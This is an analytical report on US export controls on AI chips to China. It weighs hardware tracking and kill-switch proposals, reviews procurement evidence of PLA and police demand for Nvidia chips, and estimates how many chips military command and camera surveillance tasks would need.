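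The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defence bill that the two chambers had negotiated. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill includes language from the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The negotiators may have altered the June wording, so the details above, including the exclusion for kill switches, could change.

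Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the defence bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If it passes in that form, Congress will have required tracking on new chips and barred the best of them from China. The tracking would then mainly serve to catch Blackwell chips being sent there from other countries.

### What the host can do with time and possession

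Any mechanism for locating, limiting or switching off a chip in China has to work inside a building that the Chinese state controls. The manufacturer finishes the design before the chip ships, but the state may then have the chip for five years. It can buy thousands of identical chips, ruin some of them, and have government laboratories look for ways to defeat the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues write that protection against tampering would have to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and that this needs more research.

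The economics also favour a state over a smuggler. If defeating the protection on one chip design cost 100 million dollars and the method worked on 100,000 chips, the cost would be 1,000 dollars per chip, less than 4 per cent of the reported price of an H200. A smuggler with 200 chips would face a cost of 500,000 dollars per chip and would give up. Designers aim to make each chip require separate, expensive work, so that the cost cannot be spread in this way. Both versions of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating the protection, and that estimate would be more useful than most of the current debate about whether the mechanisms are feasible.

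Supporters of hardware controls reasonably reply that many of the people who divert chips are traders rather than governments, and that a protection a state could defeat might still stop them, or at least make the chips harder to resell. Location checks therefore look more promising in Malaysia than in China. This argument is weaker if the smuggler's final customer can get help from the Chinese state.

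Ansari replies that governments should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering, since they cannot make tamper-proof ones. This is a more realistic engineering goal, and nuclear inspectors already use seals that work this way. The seals do not stop anyone from opening equipment, but a broken seal shows that somebody has. Someone still has to check the seal, however. A chip could report some kinds of interference electronically, but the host could block the report by keeping the data centre offline. An inspector would then have to visit, with permission from the host government, which has rarely granted it. Tamper-evident chips would make any inspections that China allowed more informative, but they would be a poor replacement for inspections if China refused them.

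### The risk to every other owner

A shutdown function would also endanger owners outside China. Nvidia sells the same chips to hospitals, banks and armed forces in the United States and allied countries. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in a security mechanism might learn where sensitive American systems are, or disable them. Nvidia says there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

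The reply to this is fairly convincing for location checks. The CAIS Action Fund says the owner could see and control the software, which would run separately from the chip's work and could not slow or stop it. Operators already collect more revealing data about their chips, such as power use, which can show when a company is training a model. The new software could have flaws, and a list of chip locations would interest a foreign intelligence service, but a failure would expose information, not stop the chips.

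That reply does not extend to shutdown functions, because they are designed to stop chips. Their supporters can say that an expiring licence involves no remote command for an attacker to send, and that each licence would apply to only one chip. But the system would depend on the keys that sign the licences. A thief who copied the keys could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who destroyed them or blocked the renewal service could gradually stop every chip that relied on the service. Much of the world's AI computing runs on Nvidia's chips, so a fault in that one company's licensing system could affect far more chips than a fault in one data centre.

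Allied governments would also have to decide whether they trusted Washington with the power to shut down their chips remotely. A German hospital might reasonably worry less about an American shutdown than a Chinese bank would, but the same function would work on the chips in either one.

Washington could limit these risks by putting the function only in chips for China. A flaw in it would then not affect users elsewhere, such as a German hospital. But Chinese buyers would know which chips had the function and might avoid them. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 over concerns about such a function, though Nvidia says the chip never had one.

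## What armed forces and surveillance agencies gain from the chips

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found two requests for Nvidia chips among documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had published to attract bidders. In May 2025, the PLA requested sixteen H100s. In July, it requested a server containing H20s, which are less powerful, the same month that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20.

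Such documents are the main public evidence of what the PLA does with AI chips. A request, or tender, is evidence that a unit wanted something, and an award notice names the company that won the contract. Neither proves that the goods arrived, and even a confirmed delivery does not show how the buyer used them.

### Requests and contracts for military AI

The largest study of requests, *China's Military AI Wish List* from the Georgetown research centre CSET, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

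The PLA wanted software to find ships and submarines, predict political unrest from news and social media, and make and detect deepfakes. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments.

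Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any request had led to a working system. They also saw no classified documents, which presumably cover the most sensitive programmes. They do not cite individual requests, and the ones they read are no longer online, so other researchers would struggle to check their reading.

Award notices are evidence one step closer to actual use. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and identifies 1,560 winning organisations. Only 338 of these won more than one contract. The other 1,222 appear once each, so an American exporter would have had little reason to recognise such a company as a military supplier beforehand.

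### American chips in the procurement records

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, has made the broadest search for American chips in Chinese military and government procurement records. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) covers more than 3,800 of these records and identifies 374 companies involved in the trade. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies requested specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800.

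That count of requests cannot be converted into a number of chips, because one request may cover several chips and a unit that fails to find a supplier may ask again. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that some records show suppliers agreeing to deliver, but none documents a delivery. Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, but this claim goes further than his evidence. At least one supplier probably delivered in those six years, but nobody outside China knows how many did.

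Some of the records state what the chips were for. In January 2024 a military cybersecurity unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100 chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s was working on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, apparently of how objects appear on radar and heat sensors. Another unit included four Nvidia workstations in a construction contract, where an American official would be unlikely to look for them.

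There is better evidence of completed purchases by universities. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, reviews 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the American Entity List since 2001. It bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan, about 123,000 dollars. Its cybersecurity school had already signed two seven-month contracts to use servers with eight H200s each. Each contract cost about 62,000 dollars, roughly the price of buying one H200.

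Northwestern Polytechnical has military links, but the two H200s were for its management school. Another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which engineers do for both missiles and wind turbines. Baptista found little in the records about where the chips came from. The buyer's promises failed if the chips entered China under licence, and border controls failed if smugglers brought them in.

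These purchases are small. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Buyers often hid the chips in large orders for many products.

| Study | Records | Period | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests | 2023–2024 | Request |
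| CSET | 2,857 AI-related PLA award notices | 2023–2024 | Contract |
| Costello | More than 3,800 military and government records | 2019–2025 | Request, sometimes contract |
| C4ADS | Contracts of universities and research institutions | July 2025 to January 2026 | Purchase |
| Baptista | 26 procurement and corporate records | 2026 | Purchase or rental |

Some of Nvidia's approved resellers in China also supply organisations with military ties. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations placed on the Entity List for those ties. Many of the deals may have been legal or unrelated to Nvidia, because some of its weaker products need no licence and the partners also sell other companies' equipment.

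### Official findings of 2025 and 2026

American officials describe the PLA's dependence in stronger terms. The Pentagon's annual report on China in December 2025 said the PLA still relied on American AI chips, according to a summary by the Washington think tank FDD (2025). In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese chips were still not as good (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026).

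The commission's finding and WireScreen's should probably count as one body of evidence about demand rather than as independent findings. According to 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, a Taiwanese news report, the commission cites procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which military units sought A100s, H100s and H800s. WireScreen studied the same years and largely the same chips.

In the same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee published a joint report with an annex on the AI company Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

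### Military work with DeepSeek's models

The PLA can benefit from American chips without having them, by using models that civilian laboratories trained on them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day, though most of those notices have nothing to do with AI.

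One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, write documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Another wanted it to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third, in Anhui Province, asked for a cyber range (a closed network for practising attacks) that could connect to DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

There is much less public evidence of use. In May 2025 a senior engineer at the institute that designs the J-15 and J-35 fighters said that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. He was describing work in a design office, and he had some reason to praise a Chinese model. Some military researchers were more critical, reporting that DeepSeek's models could respond unevenly on a poor network and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They also complained that other tests had used samples too small to trust.

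McFaul and Bresnick argue that because Chinese companies make the country's best models, slowing those companies will also slow the military. The argument is reasonable for tasks that need the newest model. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software is probably one of them, since the leading models of 2026 do it far better than those of 2024. The argument is less convincing for translation or report writing, where a model that the PLA has already downloaded may be good enough for years.

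American companies have contributed to Chinese military AI in other ways too. In *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, Nellis (2026) describes a letter in which Representative John Moolenaar said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports that researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. They could have done this without importing any chips, by collecting the models' answers as training data, a method called distillation.

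### Whether the PLA would avoid foreign chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He compared China's military depending on American technology to the American military depending on Chinese technology.

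The first claim is wrong as a general description of the PLA, because an organisation that distrusted Nvidia chips would not have kept trying to buy them. PLA units went on asking for the chips by name after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Costello found purchases through shell companies and American chips inside servers labelled as domestic. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Cyberspace Force, advertised again in another form after some of its requests failed.

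The New York Times points out that some of those buyers may have wanted to take the chips apart to look for weaknesses. That can hardly explain most of the requests, which included servers for particular programs and rented chips that the unit would never physically hold.

The PLA seems to prefer Chinese chips for some purposes. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick read required domestic technology. One of the largest DeepSeek contracts went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi whose systems run mainly on Huawei processors and which advertises its Chinese components. Reuters also found that organisations affiliated with the PLA sought and used Huawei chips, though it could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders (Taipei Times (2025)).

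These two findings are compatible if different units run different risks. A laboratory that cracks passwords on an offline server loses little if an American chip fails, and it can buy another, but a commander who relied on the same chip to direct missiles could lose a battle. If so, the PLA is likely to use Nvidia chips in research and training and Chinese ones in operational systems. The public records are too patchy to confirm this, and the PLA probably buys its operational systems in secret.

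Nvidia's second claim, that the PLA has enough domestic chips, is more plausible, at least for small tasks. If it is true, American chips are a convenience for the PLA because they are faster and the software for them already exists. But the convenience must be considerable, since buyers paid high prices and accepted delays to get them. Costello told The New York Times that the controls introduced "a lot of friction" and that the PLA took about a year to adapt.

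### American chips in Chinese policing

The best-documented case of Chinese police using American chips comes from Xinjiang, the western region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In November 2020, Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported in The New York Times that the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, a supercomputing site used for police surveillance, ran on Intel and Nvidia chips. The Chinese company Sugon had built the center's computers. Intel and Nvidia said they had been unaware of any misuse.

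By then the United States had begun to act against the buyers. In October 2019 it put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, including police bureaus there and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The listing stopped legal sales to the organisations named.

The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems across the country, including in Xinjiang and Tibet, until the United States imposed sanctions. Other firms had used Nvidia's chips to train patrol drones and software that recognises people by their walk. Nvidia said those relationships had ended.

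These reports show that American chips helped to build Chinese surveillance before the 2022 controls. Much less is known about which chips the police use now. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the country's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang. These were only plans, and the companies may have chosen Xinjiang for its cheap land and electricity rather than to serve the police.

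The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese police forces were trying out DeepSeek to analyse video, combine case files and advise officers. Most of these projects were pilots, and the police mainly used the model to draft documents. The foundation does not say which chips the projects used.

The PLA also buys surveillance equipment, mostly to guard its bases and watch its own staff. One request in CSET's collection was for over 1,000 cameras and more than 250 drones. Another specified storage for five million faces. Some units wanted software to recover deleted data from phones or to scan thousands of people's social media accounts. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians.

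AI chips are also only part of what makes surveillance oppressive. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that police in Xinjiang used with their central database. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity, and officers then questioned them. Ordinary servers can apply rules like these. The police needed personal records, checkpoints and many officers much more than fast chips.

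### How many chips a command staff needs

Nvidia argues that the PLA's purchases are too small to matter. Rizzo said that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more. That fairly describes training a leading model, but running a finished one takes far fewer chips.

A military command could run DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on a single server with eight H200 chips. At 8 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 671 gigabytes. The eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves room for the data being processed. PLA buyers seem to have made a similar calculation for the H20, which was originally sold with 96 gigabytes, or 768 gigabytes across eight chips. Three of their requests specified at least eight H20s to run R1, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*.

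In March 2025, DeepSeek reported that each of its servers, with eight H800s, could write about 14,800 tokens a second or read about 73,700. DeepSeek reached these speeds by pooling many servers, so a small military site would probably be slower. If the site managed only a quarter of these speeds, and an H200 were no faster than an H800, each of its servers could write about 3,700 tokens a second or read about 18,400.

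If 200 of the officers are waiting for an answer at the busiest time, and each receives 20 tokens a second, the site must generate 4,000 tokens a second, which takes 1.1 servers. If every officer also submits ten documents an hour, each 5,000 tokens long, the site must read about 13,900 tokens a second, which takes another 0.75 of a server. Two servers would be enough for the whole staff, and a third to cover breakdowns would bring the total to 24 chips.

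By 2026 many people use models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves and produce far more text than anyone reads. If each officer's agents used 100 times as many tokens, the staff would need about 2,400 chips.

### How many chips a city's cameras need

The second example is a city with a million cameras, none of which analyses its own pictures. A central system checks five frames a second from each camera for people and vehicles. A medium-sized detection model needs about 80 billion operations per frame, or 400 billion a second for each camera. Even a model of that size is too small to use a large chip efficiently, so assume that an H200 sustains 100 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of its peak. One chip could then handle 250 cameras, and the city would need 4,000 chips.

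The chips must also decompress the video. Nvidia says an H100, which has the same video circuits, can handle about 340 high-definition streams, so decompression should not be the bottleneck. Identifying each face might double the total. Sampling one frame a second instead of five would cut the total to about 800.

Searching for a face takes little computation once the system has turned it into numbers. If the system stores each face as 512 16-bit numbers, the five million faces in the PLA's request would fill about 5 gigabytes. An H200 can read that much data from its memory in about a thousandth of a second.

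The last column compares each result with 280,000 H200s, the number that IAPS calculated would match xAI's Colossus 2 training site in March 2026.

| Task | H200s needed | Share of a leading training site |
|---|---|---|
| Military base with 1,000 cameras | 4 | 0.001% |
| Assistant for 1,000 officers | 24 | 0.01% |
| Agents for 1,000 officers | 2,400 | 0.9% |
| City with a million cameras | 4,000 | 1.4% |
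| Country with 500 million cameras | 2 million | About 700% |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. That would not change the comparison much, since the first two tasks would still need fewer than a hundred chips. A server with eight H200s sells for almost 900,000 dollars on the grey market, so the 24 chips for the command staff would cost about 2.7 million dollars, far less than a fighter aircraft. The PLA could instead use about 32 of Huawei's 910Cs, based on raw processing power.

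The last row is very different, because analysing 500 million cameras centrally would take more computing power than China's whole stock of AI chips probably had at the end of 2025. Published estimates put the number of cameras in China at several hundred million. In practice the police would avoid central analysis on this scale, since they could put a cheap processor in each camera or analyse only the cameras that interested them. The shortage of chips would therefore make surveillance more selective but would not prevent it.

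### Which uses compute controls can reach

Limiting the total supply of chips can slow anything that needs a large share of them, most clearly the training of a leading model, but also mass deployment. If Chinese companies have too few chips to serve hundreds of millions of customers, each chip that the state takes for surveillance reduces the number they can serve.

The same limits barely affect a task that needs 24 chips. If all 890,000 H200s allowed under the American cap reached China, diverting 1 per cent of them would give the PLA 8,900, enough for more than 350 command staffs of the size in the example. If none arrived, the PLA could supply those staffs with Huawei chips. Restrictions on particular buyers can still raise prices and cause delays, as the Jiangnan Institute's failed requests suggest, but they only work on transactions that officials find out about.

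Some older military work needs so little computing that chip controls cannot prevent it. Control Data quoted 450 hours on a Cyber 76 for American nuclear weapons work in the 1970s. At the machine's peak speed of roughly 36 million operations a second, that is about 6 × 10¹³ operations, which an H200 could do in about two seconds. Modern weapons simulations are much more detailed, but a state does not need them to design a basic bomb. Controls on uranium and plutonium do far more than chip controls to stop a state from building one.

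Drones depend on different hardware. A drone that recognises targets by itself uses a small onboard processor. The PLA has asked for Nvidia's Jetson, a module of this kind, for a 33-pound robotic dog. Many Chinese companies make comparable processors for cars and cameras. To limit such machines, governments would have to restrict the sensors, motors or explosives, all of which China makes.

A shortage of data is probably the main limit on using AI to find submarines. The PLA wants AI to pick out objects in sonar recordings, but first it must put enough sensors in the sea and learn what the ocean normally sounds like. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese defence experts worry about collecting and managing military data, building high-end sensors, and testing AI systems properly. More H200s would do little to solve any of these problems.

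Controls on models might prevent some uses that controls on chips cannot, but only before the weights are public. Nobody can recall the copies of R1 that the PLA has downloaded. American companies can refuse Chinese military customers and try to detect people who collect their models' answers for distillation. But they cannot control which models DeepSeek and Alibaba publish. Those companies decide that themselves, subject to the Chinese government.

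The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models also reduce the compute needed for useful work, so Chinese factories can use AI and collect data from it without the best hardware. By the same reasoning, a command staff would need fewer than 24 chips if a smaller model could do the work of R1.

Offensive cyber operations fall between these cases. A single server can run a model that helps an operator write malicious code. Searching thousands of foreign networks for flaws at once requires a lot of compute, both to train a very good model and to run many copies of it for long periods. The PLA's Cyberspace Force was the largest single buyer of American AI technology in WireScreen's records. Of the PLA's known interests, offensive cyber operations would probably suffer most from a national chip shortage.
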